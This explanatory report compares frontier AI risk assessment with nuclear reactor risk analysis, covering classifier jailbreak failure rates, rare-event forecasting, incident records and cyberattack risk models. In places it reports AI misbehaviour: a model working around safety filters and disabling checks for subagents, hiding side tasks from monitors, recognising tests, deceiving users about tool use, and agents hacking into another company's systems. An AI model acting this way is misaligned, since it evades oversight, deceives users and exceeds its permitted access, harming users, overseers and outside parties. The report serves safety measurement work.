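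A nuclear plant owner who wants to test certain valves less often can compare the plant's own assessment with results from similar plants, and the NRC accepts this comparison as supporting evidence. Engineers know what a valve does and can inspect it for differences. But two AI models with the same architecture can behave very differently, because most of their behaviour comes from training.

The argument is most convincing for a smaller, cheaper version of an assessed model, which probably cannot do anything dangerous that the original could not, and least convincing for a new flagship model, which the developer built to do things the old one couldn't. Even a closely related design can differ in the one part that matters for safety, as the 737 MAX did from earlier 737s.

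### Models that anyone can download

All these controls depend on someone being in charge of the system. A reactor has a licensed owner, and a developer that keeps its model's weights private can record changes, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model if necessary. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, remove its safeguards, train it on dangerous material or connect it to new tools without telling anyone. The developer cannot trace all the copies or take them back. Someone who stole a private model's weights could use them just as freely.

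Publishing a model's weights makes some checks easier, because any researcher can then examine the model and repeat the developer's tests. Touzet and colleagues list outside researchers' lack of access to weights as one reason for uncertainty about AI risk.

Researchers can test only the versions and tools that exist at the time. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer would have to assess the most dangerous system that anyone might later build around them. If researchers found two years later that the risk was too high, the developer could stop distributing the model, but people who already had copies could keep using them.

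## What failure data does frontier AI have?

AI developers have a fair amount of data on how often individual safeguards fail, but very little on how often whole systems cause serious harm. Nuclear engineers in a similar position used failure rates for pumps and generators to estimate the frequency of accidents that had hardly ever happened. Safeguards are the closest equivalent to those components in an AI system, but their failure rates are harder to use, mainly because the rates depend on who is trying to get past the safeguards.

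### How often safeguards fail

Developers usually combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, often smaller AI models, that block dangerous requests and answers. They monitor for misbehaviour by AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own. They also check accounts so that only approved customers can use the riskiest abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a model that the company released in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which has strict filters for biology and cybersecurity, but only vetted people and organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser ones.

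Any safeguard can miss a dangerous request or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. A filter that blocked everything would never miss, so a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate.

Models trained to refuse harmful requests still comply with some of them. *Section 8*, a summary of part of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a harmless response rate of 97.84% for requests that broke the rules, so about 1 in 46 got a harmful response. The requests covered subjects such as illegal drugs and self-harm, so this is not a failure rate for catastrophic misuse.

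Refusals look weaker still when someone keeps asking. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. The share of requests that got at least one harmful answer ranged across the models from 0.3% to 16.6% with one answer per request, and from 17.9% to 99.5% with 10,000. For one version of Meta's Llama, it rose from 1.6% to 74%. Frontier models have extra filters, but repeated attempts raise an attacker's chances against those too.

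Anthropic has published detailed figures for its filters against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked testers to find an attack that would work on eight dangerous questions. They counted an attack as a serious failure if it drew answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

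| Filter system | Attempts | Serious failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1 in 53,000 |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 in 113,000 |
| Cheap filter, then a better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 1 in 114,000 |
| Version built for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 1 in 198,000 |

There were too few failures to rank the systems with confidence. Even if the last system were no better than the first, there would be a 12% chance of seeing at most one serious failure in 198,000 attempts.

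These rates also mean something different from a pump's failure rate. A pump that fails once in 1,000 starts will probably work the next time. An attacker who finds a working method after 198,000 attempts can reuse it immediately and share it with others until the developer notices and blocks it. The effort needed to find a first working method may therefore matter more than the rate. For the last system in the table, testers needed 30 hours to find the one attack that worked, out of about 1,736 total hours of testing.

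False alarms vary even more than misses. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues' newest system flagged 0.05% of requests. On a service with 100 million requests a day, that would be 50,000 refusals, nearly all of them presumably of harmless requests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a later model, Claude Fable 5, refused about 35% of the tasks in one outside test of long assignments, and another outside tester reported that it refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. Both filters may be working as intended, since ordinary customers rarely ask about dangerous subjects, while a biologist may ask about them all day. Anthropic acknowledges that it knowingly blocks some harmless uses of Claude Fable 5.1 to leave a wider safety margin.

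The published count from monitors includes only what they detected. Anthropic's monitors detected Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or switching such checks off for other agents it had started, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they examined. The company found that these actions were attempts to finish users' tasks, not to pursue the model's own goals. If the monitors detect nine out of ten such actions, the true rate is only slightly higher than the reported one, but if they detect one in a hundred, it could be as high as 1%. Anthropic also found the model unusually good at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and treats this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

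Misses in account checks are even harder to measure, because the developer learns that it approved an impostor only if someone later exposes that person.

### Why test results may not carry over to real use

Pump failure rates come from conditions much like those in which the pumps will have to work, but a filter's failure rate comes from a particular group of testers, and more skilled or more patient people may do much better. This happened with the two-stage system in the table. Testers in Anthropic's reward programme made 569,000 attempts without finding an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find such attacks, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

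The choice of test questions matters too. One part of the everyday system is a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity. When Cunningham and colleagues tried a detector of this kind on about 7,000 stored attack conversations, roughly 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. That is thousands of times the rate in the last row of the table, but the two figures do not conflict because they were calculated differently. The stored conversations came from people trying to extract dangerous information, and each success counted separately. The rate in the table is the number of whole methods of attack divided by every attempt the testers made, including those with no chance of success.

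Angell and colleagues found that, even without an attacker, rephrasing a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer who tests one version of a request may therefore learn little about the version a user sends.

Models can also recognise tests. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked the company's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of conventional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. This doesn't prove that it behaves differently when tested. But in alignment tests, its written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use, and sometimes this seemed to influence what it did. Nuclear engineers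 have a milder version of this problem. Relief valves can't detect a test, but they may behave differently in one because the pressure is different, so engineers left test results out of their estimates for these valves.

### Safeguards that miss the same attacks

Suppose an AI system has three safeguards, and each misses 1% of dangerous requests. If the misses are independent, all three fail together on

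0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or 1 request in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's misses are shared, so that the same requests get past all three. Shared misses account for 0.1% of requests. The remaining 0.9% are independent, and the combined miss rate becomes

0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. The system is a thousand times weaker than it looked, although each safeguard is as good as before. Even if only 1% of the misses were shared, the rate would be about 1 in 10,000.

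This is the common-cause failure that makes a second identical generator less useful than it seems. AI safeguards can suffer from it too, because developers may train two filters on the same examples or build both from similar models. A request disguised well enough to get past one may then get past the other. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that different safeguards gave to the same attacks, and found that the scores from two separate filter models tended to agree. Scores from the detector that reads the main model's internal activity agreed with them less, and adding that detector to a filter improved protection more than adding a second filter did. A nuclear plant's owner might buy a different make of backup generator for the same reason.

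A correlation between scores does not measure what fraction of misses the safeguards share. Engineers could estimate from years of pooled records that about 2% of failures in the motor-driven pumps described earlier were shared. For AI safeguards, the shared fraction also depends on the attacker. Random requests might get past all three safeguards only once in a million, but a determined attacker searches for the requests that do. Once the attacker has found one, the chance that all three safeguards miss it again is close to 100%.

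### Forecasting behaviour too rare for tests

Developers may test a model on thousands of requests before release, and people then send it billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to bridge this gap. For each test request they measured the probability that the model would respond with some unwanted behaviour, even if that probability was tiny. The riskiest request in a large set is usually worse than the riskiest in a small one, and the researchers found that the difference follows a fairly regular pattern:

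−log p(n) ≈ C × n^(−k).

Here p(n) is the probability for the riskiest of n requests, and C and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

As an invented example of the forecast, suppose the riskiest request in 100 produces the behaviour once in 10⁶ tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it falls by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then produce the behaviour about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could forecast this from 1,000 requests, even though the riskiest of them produces the behaviour only once in 10,000 tries.

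Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger samples of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the measured risk. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% came that close, and about a third of all forecasts were too low. Their larger samples were at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones, so a forecast for billions of requests would go well beyond the range they checked. They also drew both samples from the same source, so the method cannot predict what happens when attackers change their approach.

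Williams and colleagues made a closer comparison with real use. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the final reply and had a newer model write a new one. They counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools the model had used, and compared these rates with the rates after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and several versions of GPT-5. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real figures, but they had updated their procedure after the model's release.

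The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the observed rates, and the two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which they may be able to fix.

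Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation, because many of the rates had barely changed. The simulation was better mainly where rates had changed by at least half. For failures common enough to count, the previous model's record was often a good guide, so old data can remain useful even when a new model comes out every few months.

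Catastrophic failures are too rare for counting them to give a reliable rate. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten every day.

Researchers have ways to reach somewhat rarer events without testing billions of requests. Angell and colleagues make a deliberately unsafe version of the model, collect its harmful answers, and correct for how much less likely the original model is to give them. Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer in 10% of tries, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give it. Counting each such answer as a thousandth of a failure leads to an estimate of 1 in 10,000. The full formula is

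estimate = (1/k) × Σ hᵢ × p(answerᵢ) / q(answerᵢ),

where k is the number of answers sampled from the unsafe version, h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one, and p and q are the probabilities of that answer under the original and unsafe versions. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

Another approach splits a rare event into steps, much as an event tree does. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) to study extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power. If 10% of requests lead to a long answer, 10% of those lead to a much longer one, and so on for four steps, the final event has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Researchers can estimate each 10% from a modest sample. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 tests and no access to the model's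 weights.

All these estimates depend on the requests that researchers choose. Eshra and colleagues got very different probabilities when they generated requests differently, and they warn against treating their results as rates for real use. Angell and colleagues' method can estimate how often a model fails when someone asks a particular question, but not how often people will ask it. Underestimates can also be more harmful than overestimates, because a developer that underestimates a risk may release a model it should have held back. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes a way to score such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

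### What incident records contain

Data on whole systems come mostly from records of incidents, including public databases such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker and security companies' reports on attacks. At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, experts listed several problems with these records. Companies may publicise their successes but not their failures. Entries often record that an incident happened but not which AI tools or abilities were involved. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI helped to find or exploit them, even when other sources confirm that it did. Estimates of the damage from one incident can differ widely between sources.

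Legislators have begun to require reports. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, which Jackson and colleagues summarize as those that could contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Such laws should make the record more complete, but we can't tell from incident reports alone how many times a model ran without an incident.

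In September 2026, OpenAI described six incidents involving its AI agents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In the best-known earlier case, an OpenAI agent acting on its own hacked into a system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*). In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

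The ten cases from September and October help show what can go wrong, but they do not give a failure rate. The rate would be 1 in a million if OpenAI's agents carried out 10 million tasks in the period covered, and 1 in a billion if they carried out 10 billion. Counting tasks would not be quite enough, because an agent that edits a spreadsheet has fewer chances to do harm than one with access to a company's whole network. Nuclear engineers can count reactor-years or attempts to start a generator, but AI developers would need to agree on what to count and then publish the counts.

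The list is probably also incomplete. OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two of the October cases, both of which it rated "critical", so other serious cases may still be undiscovered or undisclosed.

Comparing companies would require common definitions and a common scale of severity. Anthropic's safety report mentions that an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident "low severity", but we don't know how OpenAI would have rated it. Nuclear analysts can score very different precursors on one scale because they have a model of the plant. When an AI agent breaks into another company's system, there is no agreed way to calculate how close the event came to a catastrophe.

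Incidents can still change a company's judgement. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The change was a reasonable response to new evidence, but its safety report's summary gives no number for either label, so a reader cannot tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

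### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

Nobody has documented a frontier model causing a catastrophe that killed very many people or cut a society off from services it depends on. OpenAI released ChatGPT four years ago, in November 2022. By the rule of three, if four years pass without such a catastrophe, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the average rate is below 0.75 a year. This bound assumes a constant rate, although the models of 2026 can do far more damage than those of 2022.

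Counting conversations instead of years gives a smaller failure rate, but it doesn't reduce the number of catastrophes we could expect next year. Suppose people had held 100 million conversations a day for all four years, or 146 billion in total, without a catastrophe. The rate would then be below about 1 in 49 billion per conversation. But people would hold another 36.5 billion conversations in the next year, so we could still expect up to 0.75 catastrophes.

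The clean record counts against the most extreme fears about past models. If catastrophes happened at an average rate of one a year, the chance of four years without one would be less than 2%. But the record is almost useless for distinguishing between the rates that a regulator might want to tell apart. The chance of four clean years is 96% if the true rate is 1 in 100 per year, and 99.96% if it is 1 in 10,000.

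### Driverless cars have a rate

Driverless taxis are one kind of AI system with failure data good enough to compare with a target. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, its cars were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020.

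Waymo could calculate this without a model of how crashes happen, because injury crashes are common enough to count. A fleet that drove about 800,000 miles without an injury crash would show with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers on this measure, and Waymo's cars have driven more than 300 times that far. The company counts its miles, and federal rules require it to report crashes. Police records show how often people crash on similar streets. Waymo adjusts the human figures to account for where in each city its cars drive, and for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that are never reported to the police.

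Outside researchers can check the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The researchers had to make many judgements. They excluded about a quarter of the crash reports, for example because the automation was off or no real crash had taken place. They judged that a typical driver would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736.

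They could not do the same for other driverless car companies, because they needed mileage to turn crash counts into rates. The law requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. OpenAI's list of incidents has roughly the same limitation for anyone estimating how often its agents misbehave, although a company could fix that part of the problem by publishing how much its agents are used.

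A human baseline would be harder to establish for frontier AI than for self-driving cars. People crash cars every day, so researchers can compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. To measure how much AI adds to the danger of cyberattacks or biological weapons, they would need to know how often people succeed without it. Jackson and colleagues expect such evidence to become scarcer as AI becomes part of ordinary work, leaving trials that compare people with and without AI as perhaps the only way to get it.

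Even Waymo has little data on the worst outcomes. Its figures imply only about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. That is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, but with so few crashes the exact rate is uncertain by a factor of several. The comparison also excludes freeways, so it doesn't measure how safe the cars are there. It treats crashes as independent events, but a faulty software update sent to the whole fleet could cause hundreds of cars to make the same mistake on the same morning. Hundreds of millions of safe miles with earlier software would not rule that out.

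## Can catastrophic AI risks be modelled the way reactor accidents are?

Analysts can break an AI catastrophe down into steps, as reactor engineers do with core damage, but they rely on judgement for most of the numbers. The models they have published since 2025 help them see where a risk comes from and which inputs matter most. The total risk estimates are much less certain than those for reactors, and there are almost no outcomes to check them against.

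### Hazards without parts

A reactor assessment depends on the failure rates of the reactor's parts. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that this approach does not carry over to modern AI models, because nobody can divide a model into components with separate failure rates and it may fail in ways its developers never considered. They compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

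An assessor can instead start from the features of the whole system, working through a structured list of what it can do, what it knows about particular fields, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. The list includes incompetence as well as competence, because a system can also do harm by being bad at a job that people trust it with. The assessor traces paths forward from each feature to possible harms, then backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible.

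For each path, the assessor picks a band for likelihood and another for severity, and writes down the evidence and assumptions. The bands cover whole orders of magnitude, because the evidence cannot support anything finer. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarise the suggested formula for likelihood:

P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

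In a hypothetical case, an assessor puts the first probability between 1 in 10 and 1, the second between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and the third between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Multiplying the three low ends gives 1 in a million, and the three high ends give 1 in 1,000. A limit of 1 in 10,000 lies between them, so the assessor cannot tell whether the system meets it. The bands are reasonable for sorting serious risks from minor ones, and they let others challenge the assessor's reasoning, but they are usually too wide to check a target.

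### From a test score to yearly damage

Murray, Barrett and their co-authors aim for narrower estimates. They multiply how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the harm if it does. They first estimate these inputs for a world without AI, then ask how much AI would change each one.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to sabotage of an electricity grid by a hostile state. Its fullest example is a ransomware attack on a company with 75 to 250 employees. A gang of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies the company's data, locks its files by encrypting them, and demands payment.

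| Input, without AI | Estimate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 10 (range 1 to 40) | Reported numbers of criminals, narrowed by assumed shares |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (range 75 to 500) | Judgement, guided by three rough calculations |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Judgement at each step, informed by surveys |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.8 million | Surveys of victims, plus an assumption about how many pay |

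The yearly damage is then

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million.

None of these inputs is measured the way a generator's failure rate is. To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues began with about 700 criminal groups and individuals who use ransomware supplied by others, and assumed about 200 of them were ten-person gangs. They then assumed that 40% of those gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That comes to about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten. The 29% comes from a survey of victims. For the share that both steal and encrypt data, the published sources were so unclear that the team chose the most usable figure.

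The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, including 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining administrator rights and 65% for reaching other computers on the network. Security companies publish a lot about successful attacks, but criminals rarely report their failures, so there is little data on how often each step fails.

The result can be roughly checked because ransomware is common. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as those in the scenario, ransom payments would total about $600 million a year. The analysis company Chainalysis put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million. The two figures are fairly close given how uncertain the inputs are, although an overestimate of one input may have cancelled out an underestimate of another. The check also covers only the estimate for a world without AI.

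To account for AI, the analysts needed to convert a model's scores on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into new values for the inputs. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to find them. Another team could repeat the measurements, but analysts have to use judgement to decide what a score means for the inputs.

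BountyBench has no reliable ranking of its tasks by difficulty, so the analysts used an AI model to rank them from 1 to 47. The best system they knew of, built on OpenAI's o3 model, had solved tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the analysts treated the system as if it could solve the first 14 tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of the first 14, along with three much harder ones.

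Murray and colleagues next used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists where data are missing. Nuclear analysts use it too. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts estimated what each input's value would be if criminals had an AI model able to solve every task up to a certain difficulty. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The nine then discussed their answers and revised them.

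These experts covered only the ransomware scenario, which alone required about 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, the analysts had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented specialists, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. The analysts also ran the simulated specialists on the ransomware scenario, which let them compare those estimates with the human experts' estimates.

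### What the estimates looked like

A computer drew input values 100,000 times to produce a range for total damage. The results for ransomware with the simulated experts were as follows.

| Yearly damage | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves the hardest tasks used |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | $9 million | $30 million |
| Most likely value | $103 million | $196 million |
| 95th percentile | $1.75 billion | $2.9 billion |

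The $103 million is not comparable with the $102 million estimated without AI, because the $102 million is a product of best guesses and the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. Outcomes above that distribution's 95th percentile add at least $87 million to the average (5% of $1.75 billion). If a regulator limited average damage, much as the NRC compares its core damage limit with a mean, compliance would depend heavily on outcomes that the estimators considered unlikely.

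For AI of October 2025, the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th, compared with about ten times or more in most reactor assessments from the 1980s.

The nine human experts predicted much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger. The two groups largely agreed on probabilities, with the simulated estimates within 6% of the human ones on average, but they disagreed about quantities such as the number of gangs, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Analysts multiply these estimates together, so small disagreements grow. For example, halving the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage per attack cuts the total damage to an eighth.

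Some answers suggest that the task was too hard or too tedious. One human expert gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable model. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a top government agency and ransomware against large companies, estimated damage fell when attackers had the AI of October 2025. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, whose ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the original estimates, which lowered the average. The two results are therefore weak evidence about whether AI helps attackers in those scenarios.

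The analysts advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They think the models can still help defenders set priorities, and that publishing specific numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Anyone who doubts the 29%, for instance, can substitute another number and see what changes.

### Steps that succeed together

Multiplying the steps of an attack is safe only if analysts allow for whatever the steps have in common. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose that a new model is equally likely to be strong or weak at hacking, and that an attack has five steps. With a strong model each step succeeds 90% of the time, and with a weak one 10%. The average for each step is 50%, so an analyst who treats the steps as independent gets

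0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

But half the time the model is strong, and all five steps then succeed with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. The true overall chance is therefore about 30%, nearly ten times the analyst's figure. Reactor engineers make the same kind of correction when two generators share an uncertain failure rate.

The ransomware model deals with part of this problem. Its estimates for each step depend on the AI model's test scores, and each run takes all its inputs from the same expert. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume that inputs are independent. Correcting this takes a lot of work because experts would have to estimate how strongly each pair of inputs is related, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five inputs to 45 for ten.

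A Bayesian network can represent such links more flexibly. It is a diagram in which each box stands for something uncertain and arrows show what influences what. In the example, one box would represent the model's hacking ability, with arrows to all five steps. If the model did well on a test, the analyst would update that box, and the chances of all five steps would rise together.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Krystal Jackson and others, 2026) proposes such a network for estimating the probability that a cyber threat crosses a limit at which a government would act, for example by ordering an audit or pausing a model's release. The network includes defences as well as attacks, so analysts can estimate how much a safeguard would lower that probability.

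The network also needs many more inputs. Each box needs a probability for every combination of its causes, so a yes-or-no box with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 of them. Attackers may respond to a new defence, and defenders may then respond to the attackers, but a standard network can show only one direction of influence because it cannot contain loops. Analysts have to extend the method to show both.

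### Measuring what AI adds

Researchers can measure some of the inputs that experts now have to guess. An uplift study compares people who have help from an AI model with people who do not, and the result could go directly into a risk model. For example, Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead on how much the probability of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would rise if AI increased by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza.

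*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial that bears on this kind of assumption, with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. Randomisation should have made the groups similar apart from the help they received, so the trial is better evidence than an expert's guess or a score on written questions.

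Still, a trial of this size can miss an effect that would matter to a risk model. If it had two equal groups and 10% of people succeeded without AI, AI help that doubled the success rate to 20% would produce a statistically significant result only about 40% of the time. Help that raised the rate to 50% would almost certainly produce one. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

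The result also applies to models from mid-2025, which developers have replaced several times since. A risk analyst in December 2026 can use the trial as a starting point for older models, but cannot soundly extend it to newer ones without another trial. The analyst also cannot apply the result to trained biologists, who may use the same help very differently, or to the other steps an attacker would have to complete.

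### Why a low total does not show that a limit is met

Even with perfect inputs, a risk model covers only the scenarios that somebody put into it. Suppose analysts model nine routes to catastrophe and estimate their combined probability at 4 in 100,000 a year, while the limit is 1 in 10,000. Any route they overlooked can only add to the total. If the nine routes had exceeded the limit, a regulator would know that the developer had missed the target, provided the estimates were right. A total below the limit does not show that the developer met the target, because the overlooked routes might contribute more than the nine together and push the total over the limit.

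For this reason, experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on the risk. A safety target needs an upper bound, a figure that the true risk is very unlikely to exceed. To get one, analysts would have to limit how much risk could come from scenarios nobody has listed.

Reactor analysts had this problem too, as the late discovery of shutdown risks showed. But every accident they were looking for had to end with an overheated core, and they could search a plant's drawings for ways the core could overheat. AI models have no such drawings, and they can contribute to harm in as many ways as people can find to use them.

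Some errors do push the estimates upwards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI model, with no working safeguards, and that defenders do not improve their methods in response. Their figure for one scenario could therefore be too high while the total for all scenarios is too low. The reviewers of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study faced the same difficulty.

The scenario method is also hard to apply to new kinds of attack, because it starts from the rate of attacks without AI and adjusts it. If no amateur has ever tried to sabotage a uranium processing plant, that rate is zero, and multiplying it by any increase still gives zero. Analysts would have to choose a new rate without any past attacks to base it on. Many of the catastrophes that worry governments are unprecedented in this way, unlike ransomware attacks, which happen every day.

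### Opponents who adapt and experts who are scarce

Most current models describe one likely method of attack against one level of defence. But attackers change their methods, as the discussion of sabotage at reactors showed, and so do defenders. For instance, the ransomware gang Clop was known for both encrypting and stealing data, but now increasingly just steals it. A model based on its old methods would need new steps and new probabilities.

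Analysts could include these reactions in the model, but each one adds inputs to estimate. They could also simulate attackers and defenders as separate decision-makers, or keep the models simple and rebuild them often. Workshop participants worried that too few people work on risk models and AI tests to keep up with new risks. They broadly agreed that analysts should update a model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only on fixed dates.

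The people best able to supply the estimates are also scarce, because they need to understand both AI and the field in question, such as microbiology or network security. Participants suggested using forecasters with good records on other subjects, but doubted whether such forecasters could judge technical questions about a single step in a cyberattack.

Simulated experts are cheap and always available, but using them means relying on AI models to estimate how dangerous AI models are. Their errors may be hardest to notice where there are no data to check them against. Jackson and colleagues also warn that more capable models could recognise what the estimates are for and give biased answers. At present, the simulated experts' main fault in the ransomware study appears to be caution about large numbers, but that finding comes from comparing them with only nine people, who may themselves be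 wrong.

### No outcomes to test against

Nobody can test a model of AI catastrophes against past events, the way an insurer can test a flood model against records of past floods, because no AI catastrophe has happened and the near misses are poorly documented. Jackson and colleagues point out that only the outcomes such a model is built to prevent could show that it is accurate.

Models of common crimes can be tested in a weaker way, by comparing their predictions with later losses. If a model predicts that AI will multiply ransomware damage by ten, and losses hardly change over the following years, some part of the model is wrong. But a 50% rise caused by AI could easily go unnoticed, because ransom payments already vary so much. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and later halved in another.

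Without outcomes to compare against, analysts can at least test how sensitive a risk model is to its inputs. An error in an input matters little if doubling that input barely changes the total, but analysts need better evidence for any input where a small change shifts the total a lot. They can also use uplift studies to check individual steps. But a model can pass all these tests and still omit an important scenario.

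Another suggestion is to build several models on different assumptions and combine them, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can weight each model by how well it predicted past weather. AI risk analysts have no such record, so agreement between their models might only reflect shared assumptions. Comparing models may still help with practical choices. If two models give different estimates of total damage but both rank the same safeguard first, a company has a good reason to start with it.

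### Loss of control

In the cyberattack scenarios, a person decides to do harm and AI makes the attempt easier. With loss of control, the danger comes from the AI systems themselves, which might, for example, evade safeguards while pursuing goals their developers never intended. An analyst has no attackers to count and no history of such events. To build their cyberattack scenarios, Murray and colleagues used MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of the steps attackers take that cybersecurity analysts share. According to Jackson and colleagues, nothing equivalent exists for loss of control.

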